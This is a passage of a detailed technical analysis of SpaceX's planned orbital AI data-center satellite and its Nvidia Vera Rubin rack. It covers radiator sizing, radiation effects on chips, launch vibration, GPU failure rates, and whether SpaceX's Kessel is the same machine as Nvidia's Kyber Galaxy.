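According to SemiAnalysis figures reported by Tom's Hardware, the station's main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts from 422 square meters of radiator and cost up to $500 million. That is 166 watts per square meter. AI1's revised radiators would have to average 1,108 watts per square meter, or 6.7 times as much.

Temperature accounts for part of the difference. The station's ammonia returns from the radiators only a few degrees above freezing, because it cools cabins and equipment meant for people. At 3°C, the formula gives 592 watts per square meter, a little over half its result at 50°C.

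That still leaves the station at 28 percent of the ideal value. Its rating has to hold with aging coatings and with heat coming in from the Earth, the Sun and the rest of the station. A panel absorbs about the same amount of heat whether it is hot or cold, so subtracting the station's whole shortfall, 426 watts per square meter, from what AI1's panels would shed at 50°C is fairer than applying the same 28 percent. The panels would then shed 687 watts per square meter, and 175 kilowatts would need about 255 square meters. AI1 should do better than this because the station isn't in a dawn-dusk orbit and has a much more crowded exterior.

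Weight may matter more than area. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* puts radiators of the station's era at about 13 watts per kilogram. At that rate, radiators for 175 kilowatts would weigh 13.5 tons, while the entire satellite would weigh about 3.6 tons if SpaceX's 70 kilowatts per ton still holds at the new peak. Forethought thinks that carbon-fiber panels with special coatings could reach 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 490 and 1,030 kilograms, light enough for the satellite. But this estimate is for passive radiators, without AI1's pumps and liquid, and Forethought acknowledges that nobody has deployed radiators this light at the necessary scale.

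### The critics and SpaceX's replies

Most critics accept that cooling in space is possible but doubt that it is practical. Rebekah Reed, a former NASA official now at Harvard, told Michigan Public (2026) that the radiators and solar arrays would require either very large satellites or very large constellations. Scientific American adds that large radiators add significant launch mass. Dividing the rack among smaller satellites wouldn't reduce the total area of radiators and solar arrays, and the GPUs would have to exchange data over laser links instead of NVLink.

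AI1 would be wider than a Boeing 747, which supports Reed's point about size. SpaceX answers that it can build and launch such satellites cheaply, a claim about cost more than physics.

Musk said in March that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", and pointed to more than 10,000 Starlink satellites. Those satellites are good evidence that the company can mass-produce satellites that keep their electronics cool, but weaker evidence for AI1. A current Starlink satellite has about 3 kilowatts of solar power, according to gabzotronic, and AI1's chips would use 58 times that on average. The newer Starlink V3 would be a better precedent, because SpaceX says that AI1 borrows V3's solar arrays and thermal systems, according to TechSpot. The engineer Ian Dahl called AI1 the simpler design because it doesn't need Starlink's large antennas, but leaving them out doesn't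 make AI1's 158-square-meter radiator easier to build.

SpaceX also claims on its page that AI1 cuts the power spent on cooling by an order of magnitude compared with data centers on the ground, because it has no chillers, cooling towers or fans. Pumps use little power, so the claim is plausible for an ordinary data center. The advantage over the same rack on Earth is smaller, because outside air is cooler than 45°C almost everywhere and a ground operator can often do without chillers too.

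SpaceX was more cautious in its May filing for the share sale, where it said that orbital data centers relied on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist", according to Buntz. A few weeks later, Musk said in the AI1 video that no missing "magic" was needed. Neither statement deserves much weight, because companies list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and the video was part of a pitch to investors. Nvidia, which has its own interest in the project, wrote in its August announcement that power and heat impose "dramatically different constraints" in orbit.

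The calculations support Musk on the basic physics. About 200 square meters of radiator at ordinary coolant temperatures would handle AI1's average power, and such a radiator requires no new discovery. The calculations also suggest that the reported 158 square meters is too small an area for continuous operation at 175 kilowatts, unless Rubin can run on coolant about 10°C warmer than Nvidia specifies for use on the ground.

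## Radiation, launch vibration and repair

Nobody can visit an AI1 satellite after launch, so the rack has to survive the trip to orbit and then work for years with only the parts on board. During that time, radiation disturbs its chips and temperature swings strain its joints. The published tests suggest that SpaceX will probably lose more GPUs to ordinary hardware failures than to radiation, though radiation gets most of the attention.

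### What radiation does to a chip

At 600 kilometers, most of the radiation reaching shielded electronics is fast protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field. These protons come closest to the ground over the South Atlantic, so a satellite receives much of its dose in short passes through that region. Cosmic rays, which are atomic nuclei from outside the solar system, arrive constantly, and solar storms add bursts of protons.

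A particle that passes through silicon knocks electrons loose along its path. If enough of this charge collects in a memory cell, a stored one turns into a zero, or the reverse. Such a bit flip does no lasting damage, and the cell works normally once rewritten. Benjamin Lee, an engineering professor at the University of Pennsylvania whom Hively quotes, says smaller transistors flip more easily because they need less charge to represent a one. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) says that sensitivity historically fell with newer processes, but not below 5 nanometers. Rubin uses a 3-nanometer process.

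A latch-up is more serious. Chips contain unintended transistor structures between the power supply and ground, which normally stay off. A particle can switch one on, and current then flows until something cuts the power or the circuit burns out. Satellites guard against this with sensors that cut the power when the current jumps. But a GPU draws around 2,000 amperes at roughly one volt, so a few extra amperes are hard to detect. Its core has some protection because a latch-up usually needs more than about a volt to sustain itself. Storage drives and power converters run at higher voltages, so they lack this protection. In a converter, a particle can also destroy a power transistor directly. This risk rises with voltage, which is a drawback of using an 800-volt supply in orbit.

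The third effect is a slow buildup of charge in a chip's insulating layers, which over the years makes its transistors leak more current and switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the total radiation dose in rads. For a sun-synchronous orbit at about 650 kilometers, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate 150 rads a year behind the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, or 750 over five years. AI1's orbit is slightly lower, so its dose should be similar or a little smaller.

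Ten millimeters of aluminum shielding weighs 27 kilograms per square meter, and a machine 0.40 meters high and 1.07 meters wide and deep has about four square meters of surface. Covering it would take 108 kilograms, over a fifth of Nvidia's 500-kilogram target, although the satellite's structure and the cold plates can provide part of the protection. Thicker walls help more against the slow damage than against bit flips, because a 67-megaelectronvolt proton can cross 18 millimeters of aluminum and many cosmic rays can cross far more.

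### Google's proton test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google ran the published test closest to the one Kessel needs. They exposed a Trillium TPU, Google's own AI chip, and its AMD host server to 67-megaelectronvolt protons at a cyclotron in Davis, California. The beam covered the whole chip package, including its stacks of fast memory, while the chip ran memory tests, calculations and a working AI model. Even at its lowest intensity, the beam delivered a year's dose in 75 minutes.

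Slow damage appeared first in the memory, which showed irregularities after 2,000 rads, the dose it would receive over 13 years in this orbit. One chip received 15,000 rads, a century's dose, and still passed all the other tests. Slow damage is therefore unlikely to end a five-year mission.

Temporary errors were much more common. The table converts Google's figures to yearly rates at 150 rads and multiplies them by the number of processors in a rack. This assumes that a Rubin GPU has the same error rate as a Trillium, and a Vera CPU the same rate as Google's host.

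| Type of error | Average dose per event | Events per year, one processor | Events per year, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result without any warning | 17 rads | 8.8 | 635 |
| Memory error that the chip detects but can't correct | 44 rads | 3.4 | 245 |
| Crash of the AI chip | 5,000 rads | 0.03 | 2 |
| Crash of the host's CPU | 450 rads | 0.33 | 12 |
| Crash caused by the host's memory | 400 rads | 0.38 | 14 |

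This comes to almost two silent errors a day and an uncorrectable memory error every 36 hours. Rubin would probably do worse because it is bigger. Its two pieces of computing silicon could double the silent errors, and it has nine times Trillium's 32 gigabytes of fast memory. If memory errors rise in proportion, the rack would have about six uncorrectable ones a day. The CPUs' 55,300 gigabytes of slower memory could add many more crashes than the table shows. Newer memory may have better correction or more fragile cells, so all these figures could be several times too high or too low.

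Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of Rubin or its memory. Google's test used only protons, but cosmic rays also include heavier nuclei, which leave far more charge behind and are more likely to cause a latch-up. AMD tests its space-grade chips with protons, heavy ions and gamma rays. Google's result also comes from only one chip. If one chip survives 20 missions' worth of protons, we can be 95 percent confident only that the destructive failure rate is no higher than 0.15 per chip over five years. At that rate, a rack would lose 11 of its 72 GPUs. The true rate is probably much lower, but a test of one chip can't show that.

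The only published record of a data-center GPU in orbit is much less informative. The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 in November 2025, mainly to test whether it could run reliably despite vacuum, radiation and repeated heating and cooling, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*. Starcloud says the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini and trained a small language model in December, so the GPU worked for at least several weeks. But a single GPU would need years in orbit to have as many errors as a 72-GPU rack has in a month, and a successful training run doesn't show how many errors occurred along the way.

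### The parts around the GPU

SpaceX reportedly wants to choose its own suppliers for much of Kessel's other hardware, and radiation makes that choice more important. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) describes a proton test of four commercial solid-state drives. The two Western Digital models needed a power cycle a tenth as often as the other two, one of which the beam permanently destroyed. At an altitude of 500 kilometers, each Western Digital drive would need about one power cycle every two years. If each of the rack's 18 compute trays had one drive, the rack would need about nine power cycles a year with the Western Digital models and about 90 with the others.

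*Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) describes proton-beam tests of a small image-recognition system. During one fault, the system misclassified 39 images in a row, each time naming a category that none of the test images belonged to. It still ran at normal speed, and its logs, memory test and power readings showed nothing unusual. The experiment used a narrow beam centered on the main chip and a wider beam that also hit the memory and other circuits on the board. All nine faults began under the wider beam. Testing Nvidia's packages alone would therefore not be enough to qualify a board that SpaceX designed around them.

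### Correcting errors and restarting

Starlink satellites use some radiation-hardened chips, according to *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026). But the paper rules them out for AI computing because they are expensive, slower than commercial chips and several manufacturing generations behind. SpaceX could still use one to monitor the trays and restart any that freeze. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends such a mix, with hardened parts for critical functions and commercial chips for the rest.

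Memory has the most efficient defense, error-correcting code, which stores extra bits with the data. It commonly adds eight bits to each group of 64, enough to correct any single flipped bit in the group and detect any two. The system also reads through its memory regularly and repairs single flips before a second one can occur in the same group. Stacked memory is harder to protect. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) explains that one particle can flip a cluster of neighboring cells there, so designers need stronger codes or have to spread neighboring cells across different groups.

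When correction fails, the software has to reload the damaged data or restart. Lee's main concern is that doing this again and again slows the computer down. For a rack that answers questions, the loss looks tolerable. If six errors a day each stop all 72 GPUs for five minutes, the rack loses 2 percent of its time. Training costs more, because the system has to save its progress at regular intervals (checkpoints) and repeat the work since the last one after each failure. The best interval is roughly:

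interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

If saving takes 30 seconds and a failure occurs every four hours, the best interval between saves is about 15 minutes. Saving and repeating lost work then take 6 to 7 percent of the time, not counting restarts.

Silent errors are harder to handle because nothing triggers a restart. A flip in an intermediate result usually affects one answer at most. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the rate at about one in three million answers, assuming one answer per second, and consider that acceptable, but leave training an open question. A flip in a stored parameter can affect every later answer, as in the run of 39 images, so the software should compare its parameters with a clean copy from time to time. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a stronger method, lockstep, in which two chips do every calculation and compare results. Using lockstep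 for everything would halve the rack's output.

Nvidia has published little about which of these defenses Kyber Galaxy uses. *Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) describes the hardware as radiation-tolerant and able to recover from bit flips. GeekRadar found the same two claims in Nvidia's design notes and points out that the important measure for users is how often the machine has to stop. Nvidia calls the design "space-qualified" on its product page but gives no radiation dose, error rate or lifetime there. An ordinary Rubin rack with error correction, some shielding and automatic restarts might fit that description.

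### Launch vibration

A rocket's engines and the roar around it shake the payload at frequencies from about 20 to 2,000 hertz. Every part of the machine has a natural frequency at which it swings most. For random vibration of strength *P* at that frequency *f*, and an amplification factor *Q*, engineers estimate the average acceleration in units of gravity as:

acceleration = √(π/2 × *f* × *Q* × *P*)

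With a *Q* of 10 and a *P* of 0.04 g² per hertz, which are plausible for electronics, a board with a natural frequency of 100 hertz shakes at about 8 g and moves 0.2 millimeters. At 300 hertz it shakes at 14 g but moves only 0.04 millimeters. A stiffer board therefore accelerates more but bends much less, and bending causes most of the damage.

Launch vibration breaks solder joints first. The board flexes but the large, stiff chip package on it does not, which strains the joints near the package's corners. Each Rubin package also has a metal cold plate on top, and the plate's weight pulls on the same joints unless separate supports hold it.

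Vibration makes connector contacts rub against each other. Movements of a few hundredths of a millimeter can wear through the gold plating, and the metal underneath then corrodes and conducts badly. The trays could also strain the midplane by pushing on it. At 10 g, an 18.5-kilogram tray pushes with a force equal to the weight of 185 kilograms, so SpaceX would have to clamp every tray to the frame to keep that load off the connectors.

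### Heating and cooling

Materials expand by different amounts as they warm. If a package expands by five millionths less per degree than its board, a joint 40 millimeters from the center shifts by 8 micrometers when both warm by 40°C. Enough repeated shifts crack the solder. As a rule of thumb, halving the temperature swing makes a joint last about four times as many cycles.

AI1 passes through Earth's shadow about 7,000 times in five years. If batteries keep the chips running during each pass, the temperature inside the rack hardly changes. If SpaceX slows or stops the chips to save on batteries, each pass puts the solder through another thermal cycle. Protecting the solder may therefore help justify the cost of larger batteries.

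Temperature changes strain a large multilayer board in two further ways. Its resin and copper expand by different amounts, which can crack the plated holes. If the resin expands by 30 millionths more per degree than the copper, warming by 40°C stretches the copper by 0.12 percent, close to the point where it deforms permanently. The board also expands less than an aluminum frame, by about a quarter of a millimeter over 0.80 meters, so its mounts have to let it slide. But the midplane produces almost no heat and should change temperature less than the GPUs.

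In vacuum, plastics and adhesives slowly release vapor, which can settle on lenses or on the white coating of the radiators. Faisal reports that Kyber Galaxy uses materials chosen to release little of it.

### Whether a midplane is safer than cables

No published test compares Kessel's midplane with the cable cartridges, so any judgment between them is an inference. Both designs need connectors at every tray, and those contacts are probably the weakest point in either. Cables can bend when trays move slightly, which protects the contacts, but a loose bundle can rub or pull on its ends. Technicians tie cable bundles down firmly, and satellites have flown with them for decades. A rigid midplane has no cables to come loose, but it passes movement from one tray to the next.

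The midplane is probably safer than cable cartridges during launch, as long as the frame holds the trays. Its advantage is less clear over years of temperature cycles, because it has plated holes that can crack and cables don't. A midplane is hard to replace, but in orbit nobody could replace a cartridge either. Radiation isn't a concern because the midplane has no transistors. Nvidia and SpaceX chose a midplane for Kyber Galaxy, which suggests that their engineers expect it to survive, but they also had to save space.

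### How many GPUs would last five years

Meta's experience with its Llama 3 model gives a rough failure rate for GPUs on the ground. Hively notes that hardware failures interrupted the training as often as every three hours. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs:

8,766 hours per year ÷ 3 hours ÷ 16,384 GPUs ≈ 0.18 interruptions per GPU per year

Meta attributed 59 percent of the interruptions to the GPUs and their memory, a rate of 0.105 per GPU per year. Many of those GPUs would have worked again after a restart. The table shows how many of 72 GPUs would survive five years in three cases: every interruption permanently disables a GPU, only the interruptions attributed to GPUs do, or only a quarter of those do. It assumes a constant failure rate, so the share of GPUs still working after *t* years is e^(−rate × *t*). The last column assumes that each failure disables a whole tray, for example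 because of a coolant leak or a shared power converter.

| Permanent failures per GPU per year | Working after five years if GPUs fail singly | Working after five years if each failure disables a tray of four |
|---|---|---|
| 17.8% | 30 | 2 |
| 10.5% | 43 | 9 |
| 2.6% | 63 | 43 |

The bottom row, in which most failures affect a single GPU, seems the most realistic of the three. New hardware fails more often in its first months, and SpaceX can run each rack on the ground for a few weeks and replace the weak parts before launch. But Meta's GPUs had cooler surroundings and did not go through a launch.

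Google's technicians replace failed TPUs by hand, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare capacity the simplest substitute for such repairs in orbit. SpaceX could divide a model among 64 GPUs and keep eight in reserve, or use those eight for less important work until it needs them. At a failure rate of 2.6 percent a year, the average rack would use up its reserve after four and a half years. At 10.5 percent, the reserve would last 13 months, after which SpaceX would have to switch to smaller models or divide them differently. The NVLink switches have a similar reserve, since each switch tray that fails reduces the GPUs' bandwidth by a ninth of the original total.

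Spare GPUs don't help if a shared part fails. The midplane, the busbar and the satellite's power and steering systems serve all 72 GPUs. If these parts together had a 3 percent chance of failing each year, 14 percent of satellites would stop working within five years. Hively writes that many people expect SpaceX to launch new satellites with newer chips instead of repairing old ones. Google assumes that a Starlink satellite lasts five years.

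### Meteoroid damage to the coolant loops

A leak is among the worst shared failures, because the GPUs can't run without coolant. The radiators are the most exposed part of the cooling system. At 158 square meters, they have 316 square meters of surface, counting both faces. A standard model of meteoroids near the Earth gives roughly 0.01 hits per square meter per year by grains of 0.4 millimeters or more. At 20 kilometers per second, such a grain can pierce about 2 millimeters of aluminum. Most hits would only make a hole in the metal between the pipes. If pipes with walls that thin lie behind 5 percent of the surface, the expected number of leaks is:

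0.01 × 316 m² × 5 years × 0.05 ≈ 0.8

A satellite with one unprotected loop would therefore have about a 55 percent chance of losing its coolant within five years. Space debris, which is common at this altitude, would raise the risk.

AI1's shielding and redundant pumping loops reduce this risk. If two loops each had half the pipes and could run alone, the chance of losing both would be about 11 percent without shielding. The shielding should lower it considerably. Redundancy also protects against pump failures. Astronauts replaced faulty ammonia pumps on the space station in 2010 and 2013, but SpaceX can't replace AI1's pumps in orbit.

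A satellite that lost one loop might have to reduce its power. If each loop served separate panels, half the radiator area would remain, enough to radiate about 87 of the 175 kilowatts at the same temperature. If pipes from both loops instead alternated across every panel, the working loop could still use most of the surface, but the design would need more pipes and weigh more.

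## Nvidia's own space hardware and its relation to Kessel

Nvidia announced two computers for orbit in 2026. In March it announced the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, for spacecraft with limited room and power, and in December it announced Kyber Galaxy. Kessel and Kyber Galaxy may be the same machine. Kyber Galaxy has the same processors that SemiAnalysis reported for Kessel, also uses a midplane instead of cable cartridges, and will fly on SpaceX's Starmind satellites.

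### The Space-1 module

Jensen Huang introduced Space-1 at GTC on March 16. According to Nvidia (2026), the module closely links a Rubin GPU with a CPU and can run large language models in orbit. Nvidia didn't give the module's weight, power draw or number of GPUs, and said only that it would be available "at a later date". Mobility Engineering's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* (2026) lists six chips, including an NVLink switch and an Ethernet switch, but these make up the whole Rubin platform for data centers. Space-1 probably doesn't include all six, because a small module has little use for a switch chip that can connect 72 GPUs.

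Nvidia said the Rubin GPU on the module delivers up to 25 times as much AI computing as an H100, the older GPU that Starcloud put in orbit in November 2025. It didn't explain the figure, but the chips' peak speeds give the same ratio. In December, Nvidia (2026) rated Kyber Galaxy at up to 3.6 exaflops (3.6 billion billion calculations per second) in NVFP4, a format that stores each number in about four bits:

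3,600 petaflops ÷ 72 GPUs = 50 petaflops per GPU

The H100 doesn't support four-bit calculations of this kind. Its eight-bit peak is about 2 petaflops, a twenty-fifth of Rubin's four-bit peak. When both chips use eight-bit numbers, Rubin is only about 8.5 times as fast. Many language models can answer questions using four-bit numbers with little loss of accuracy, so the 25-fold difference can be relevant, depending on the model.

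On a satellite, power matters more than speed per chip. A Rubin GPU draws up to 2,300 watts and an H100 about 700, so Rubin does 7.6 times as much work per watt as the H100 by Nvidia's measure, and 2.6 times as much with eight-bit numbers.

### Who the module was for

Nvidia named six companies in the March announcement: Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications, Planet Labs, Sophia Space and Starcloud. They were customers for Nvidia's space products in general, but only Aetherflux said it would use Space-1. Aetherflux wants to build constellations that serve as hubs for AI computing, according to Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026). Kepler and Sophia Space chose Jetson Orin, a much smaller computer that draws tens of watts. Planet, which photographs the Earth every day, also uses Jetson on its Pelican satellites.

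Nvidia dates its first AI computing in orbit to 2018. Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* counts Starcloud's H100 as the only Nvidia processor in space before the new line, but that is true only of Nvidia's data-center GPUs.

A company can add a module to a satellite built for another job, such as photographing Earth, and use it to process the images on board. A 72-GPU rack, by contrast, needs so much power and cooling that engineers have to design the satellite around it.

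The table shows how the requirements grow. The figures are based on the standard rack's lower rating of 180 kilowatts, divided evenly among the GPUs, and on AI1's reported 250 watts per square meter of solar panel and 1.1 kilowatts per square meter of radiator. The solar panel areas don't include power for the satellite's other needs.

| | One GPU | Four GPUs | 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for computing | 2.5 kW | 10 kW | 180 kW |
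| Solar panels | 10 m² | 40 m² | 720 m² |
| Radiators | 2.3 m² | 9 m² | 164 m² |
| Fast memory | 288 GB | 1,152 GB | 20,736 GB |

A satellite much smaller than AI1 could power one GPU, but one GPU can't hold a model with two trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, which nearly fills the memory of four GPUs.

### The partnership with SpaceX

SpaceX was not among the companies in the March announcement. It committed to Nvidia on August 4, during its first earnings call, when Musk said it would build "exclusively on Nvidia" because he considered Vera Rubin the best AI computer. Starlust's *SpaceX and Nvidia join hands for the orbital launch* quotes him at length. 0dev's *SpaceX and NVIDIA Partner to Launch Vera Rubin-Powered Starmind AI1 Satellite*, a weaker source, describes a partnership to launch AI1's computing payload. The exclusivity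 seems to bind only SpaceX, since Nvidia remains free to sell space hardware to SpaceX's competitors.

On August 24, Nvidia (2026) confirmed that an optimized version of the standard rack would be the basis for the first Starmind satellite. StorageReview's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok* (2026) notes that the announcement was mainly about CPUs, which SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, was buying to run its Grok models. AI agents rely on CPUs to run code and search for information.

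Musk gave more detail in a post on X the same day, which KOCPC reproduces. He wrote that SpaceX, in partnership with Nvidia, "has designed a space-optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 system" to launch in the fourth quarter of 2027, with "significant scale in 2028". KOCPC attributes the launch date to Nvidia, but Nvidia's August release contains no date. Nvidia also described the work as less advanced than Musk did, saying the companies were still adapting the rack to orbit. Both descriptions could be accurate if the overall design was complete and the detailed engineering was not.

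Nvidia says the satellites will use the same architecture and software as data centers on the ground. SpaceX could then move a model from a ground rack to a satellite without changing how it is split among the GPUs. This is a good reason to keep all 72 GPUs in one NVLink group, even though a smaller group would be easier to cool.

### What Kyber Galaxy is

Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy on December 1 at a GTC event in Washington. The name is easy to confuse with Kyber, the reportedly delayed ground rack for 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs. Kyber Galaxy has 72 ordinary Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the same as the standard rack.

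EconoTimes' *Nvidia Develops Orbital Kyber Galaxy System for SpaceX’s 2027 Launch* (2026) mistakenly gives a count of 32 CPUs. The standard rack has one CPU for every two GPUs, and 72 GPUs can't be divided evenly among 32 CPUs. The article also says Kyber Galaxy is a third of the size of a Kyber rack, but GeekRadar reports that Nvidia compared it with the standard rack. Kyber Galaxy has as many GPUs as the standard rack and half as many as a Kyber rack, so being a third of the size would mean using a third as much space per GPU as the standard rack, but two thirds as much as a Kyber rack.

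GeekRadar describes 18 compute blades and nine switch blades (the same kind of module as trays), which Nvidia connects through a midplane. The one-third figures for weight and volume are Nvidia's targets, so the finished machine could be larger or heavier. According to GeekRadar, these figures cover only the computing hardware, which supports the view that Buck's 500 kilograms excludes the radiators and solar arrays.

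The space version's 3.6 exaflops match the peak that Nvidia lists for the standard rack. But Nvidia hasn't published the power Kyber Galaxy draws or the speed it can sustain, and AI1's average power of 175 kilowatts is probably too low for the GPUs to run at top speed continuously.

Nvidia is aiming for a launch in 2027. TechSpot points out that the company gave no firm delivery date and included its usual warning that features will arrive "when-and-if-available". Under Musk's August schedule, the first launch would take place between October and December. The U.S. Federal Communications Commission removed one legal obstacle in late November when it approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million Starmind satellites, according to Slashdot.

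An on-time launch wouldn't show that the midplane is ready for mass production, because the first satellite needs only one working board. If only 43 percent of boards work, as in the earlier 84-layer illustration, a manufacturer that makes six has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one that works. Making enough working boards for the hundreds or thousands of racks needed for "significant scale" would be much harder.

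### Why Nvidia wants a rack in orbit

Nvidia gives two reasons for building Kyber Galaxy. The first is rising demand on Earth, where the company says token use has grown more than 35-fold this year. It presents orbit as a place to add computing without waiting for power and cooling on the ground. The second is that a satellite can take more pictures than it can transmit, so computers in orbit could pick out the useful ones, or analyze them and send only the result.

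TechSpot finds the second reason more concrete, and satellites already do this kind of work. GeekRadar gives the example of Φsat-2, a European Space Agency satellite that identifies cloud-covered images on board. But such tasks suit small modules better than a 72-GPU rack. A Jetson next to the camera can discard cloudy pictures immediately, whereas a separate computing satellite must first receive them over a radio or laser link. The rack becomes useful when a job needs a large model or combines images from many satellites.

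Starmind therefore depends mainly on demand from Earth. A user on the ground sends a question up and gets an answer back, and the images aren't used. Whether that makes sense depends on how its cost compares with that of a ground data center, and Nvidia's announcement contains no prices.

### Who supplies what

Nvidia says on its product page that it provides the computing system. Its partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch operations. For Starmind, SpaceX would do all of that itself.

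The boundary is least clear for cooling. A cold plate has to sit directly on the GPU, so Nvidia presumably designs the cold plates and the machine's internal pipes. The pumps and radiators belong to the satellite. Somebody has to guarantee the coolant's temperature and flow where the two systems meet, and neither company has published those figures. They would show whether Rubin can run on the warmer coolant that AI1's reported radiator area seems to require.

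Nvidia and SpaceX also plan to turn their work into a reference architecture, a standard design that other companies can build on. This would help potential competitors of SpaceX, such as Starcloud and Aetherflux, but few of them could use the full machine soon because they would need a satellite about as powerful as AI1 and a way to launch it. Nvidia mentions partners across the space industry in its announcement but names no buyer for Kyber Galaxy besides SpaceX. The five hardware makers whose products Nvidia describes on its product page all use Jetson.

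### The smaller version and the end of Space-1

Kyber Galaxy comes in two classes, NVL72 and NVL4, so the smaller version should have four GPUs. It would be far easier to build because it wouldn't need switch trays or a large midplane. Each Rubin GPU has 36 NVLink ports and could connect 12 of them directly to each of the other three GPUs, providing 600 gigabytes per second in each direction between each pair. Nvidia hasn't published the layout, but a four-GPU machine could fly even if the large midplane were delayed.

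Nvidia's product page no longer lists Space-1. In May, New Space Economy's *NVIDIA Space Computing Brings Accelerated AI Into the Space Economy* (2026) counted four product families on the page, the same number as in the March announcement. In August the page, Nvidia's *Space Computing*, still included the phrase "on-orbit analytics, autonomous scientific discovery, and rapid insight generation", nearly the same words Nvidia had used for Space-1. The December version lists Kyber Galaxy as the only Rubin product for orbit, alongside the smaller Jetson and IGX Thor computers.

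Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced that it canceled or renamed the Space-1 module. Most likely the NVL4 version replaced it, since both offer Rubin GPUs to companies that can't power a full rack. It is less clear whether the hardware changed. If Space-1 already had four GPUs, the change may be little more than a new name. If it had one, the new version needs about four times the power, and customers with smaller satellites no longer have an option between a Jetson or IGX Thor, which draws up to roughly 130 watts, and the new version, which draws about 10 kilowatts.

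Aetherflux has the most at stake because it is the only company that has publicly chosen Space-1. A four-GPU machine could suit its planned constellation, but only if its satellites can carry 40 square meters of solar panels for the computer alone.

### Whether Kessel is Kyber Galaxy

As of early December 2026, Nvidia, SpaceX and SemiAnalysis don't seem to have said publicly whether Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are the same machine. The table compares what is known about them.

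| | Kessel | Kyber Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | SemiAnalysis, unless noted | Nvidia, unless noted |
| Processors | 72 Rubin GPUs, 36 Vera CPUs | The same |
| Modules | 18 compute trays, nine switch trays | 18 compute blades, nine switch blades |
| NVLink connections | Passive 84-layer midplane | Midplane, number of layers unknown |
| Designer | SpaceX | Nvidia and SpaceX |
| Supply | Nvidia sells chip packages; SpaceX chooses suppliers for much of the rest | Nvidia provides the computing system |
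| Use | Ground and orbit | Orbit |
| Size | 9U high, according to a rumor | About a third of the standard rack |
| First use in orbit | 2027, according to FUNDA | 2027; fourth quarter, according to Musk |

Kessel and Kyber Galaxy have the same numbers of processors and modules, but any close variant of the standard rack would share them, so this is weak evidence that the two are the same machine. The midplane is better evidence, because SemiAnalysis described a 72-GPU machine with a midplane three weeks before Nvidia announced one, and both are meant for SpaceX's satellites. Either Kessel is SpaceX's name for Kyber Galaxy, or SpaceX was working on two such machines at once. Working on two would mean designing and testing two sets of boards for launch in the same year, with no obvious benefit.

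The names Kessel and Kyber are only weak evidence of a connection. Both come from *Star Wars*, in which Kessel is a planet and kyber crystals power lightsabers. But Nvidia was already using Kyber for its ground rack, and SpaceX named its Falcon rockets after the Millennium Falcon, so each company could have chosen its name independently.

The size figures don't rule out a match either, since a 9U machine could have a third of the standard rack's volume if it were wider or deeper. Kessel's use on the ground also doesn't rule one out. Musk said in August that SpaceX would use the space version's form factor in its ground data centers too, but Nvidia has no reason to advertise that use, because it already sells other customers the standard rack for the ground.

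Nvidia's product page and SemiAnalysis's account conflict mainly over supply. If SpaceX buys bare chip packages and has other companies make the boards, Nvidia isn't providing the complete computing system. But Nvidia wrote the page for all potential customers, and a company that helped design the machine may have negotiated different terms. SpaceX could build its own copies while Nvidia sells finished ones to everyone else. SemiAnalysis could also be right about the machine and wrong about the purchasing, because purchasing arrangements are harder to learn from engineers or board suppliers than the number of trays.

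Kessel and Kyber Galaxy are probably the same basic design, but they may differ in detail. Only the ground version needs fast network cards, and it doesn't need low-outgassing materials or radiation shielding, which would add to its cost.

If this is right, Kessel is less of a break with Nvidia than the first reports suggested, including IT之家's headline, which described it as an attempt to reduce SpaceX's dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia's engineers would have helped design the midplane and would know how their chips behave on it, which would lower the risk that the 72 GPUs fail to work as one machine. It wouldn't make the board easier to manufacture. Nor would it confirm the 84 layers, because Nvidia hasn't said how many Kyber Galaxy's midplane has.

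A layer count from Nvidia or a board maker would be the quickest test of the match. If Kyber Galaxy's midplane also has 84 layers, a coincidence is very unlikely. A different number would be harder to interpret, since SpaceX could have changed the board after November or SemiAnalysis could have miscounted.

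## The forecast of 10,000 racks and 5 gigawatts by 2028

GF Securities analyst Jeff Pu, who wrote about Kessel on November 10, 2026, expects SpaceX to have about 10,000 racks in orbit by 2028, with a total capacity of 5 gigawatts. According to EconoTimes, he estimates that each rack will use 280 kilowatts on average and 350 to 400 kilowatts at peak. The racks would launch on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, which the company wants to make fully reusable. Pu assumes that SpaceX will have four working Starship pads by the end of 2027 and will launch twice a week during the second half of that year.

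SpaceX has not announced the 5-gigawatt figure or this launch schedule. Its data centers on the ground had a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts on September 30, 2026, up from 0.6 a year earlier. Even if "by 2028" means the end of that year, Pu's forecast would require SpaceX to go from zero to almost three times that ground capacity in orbit in a little over two years.

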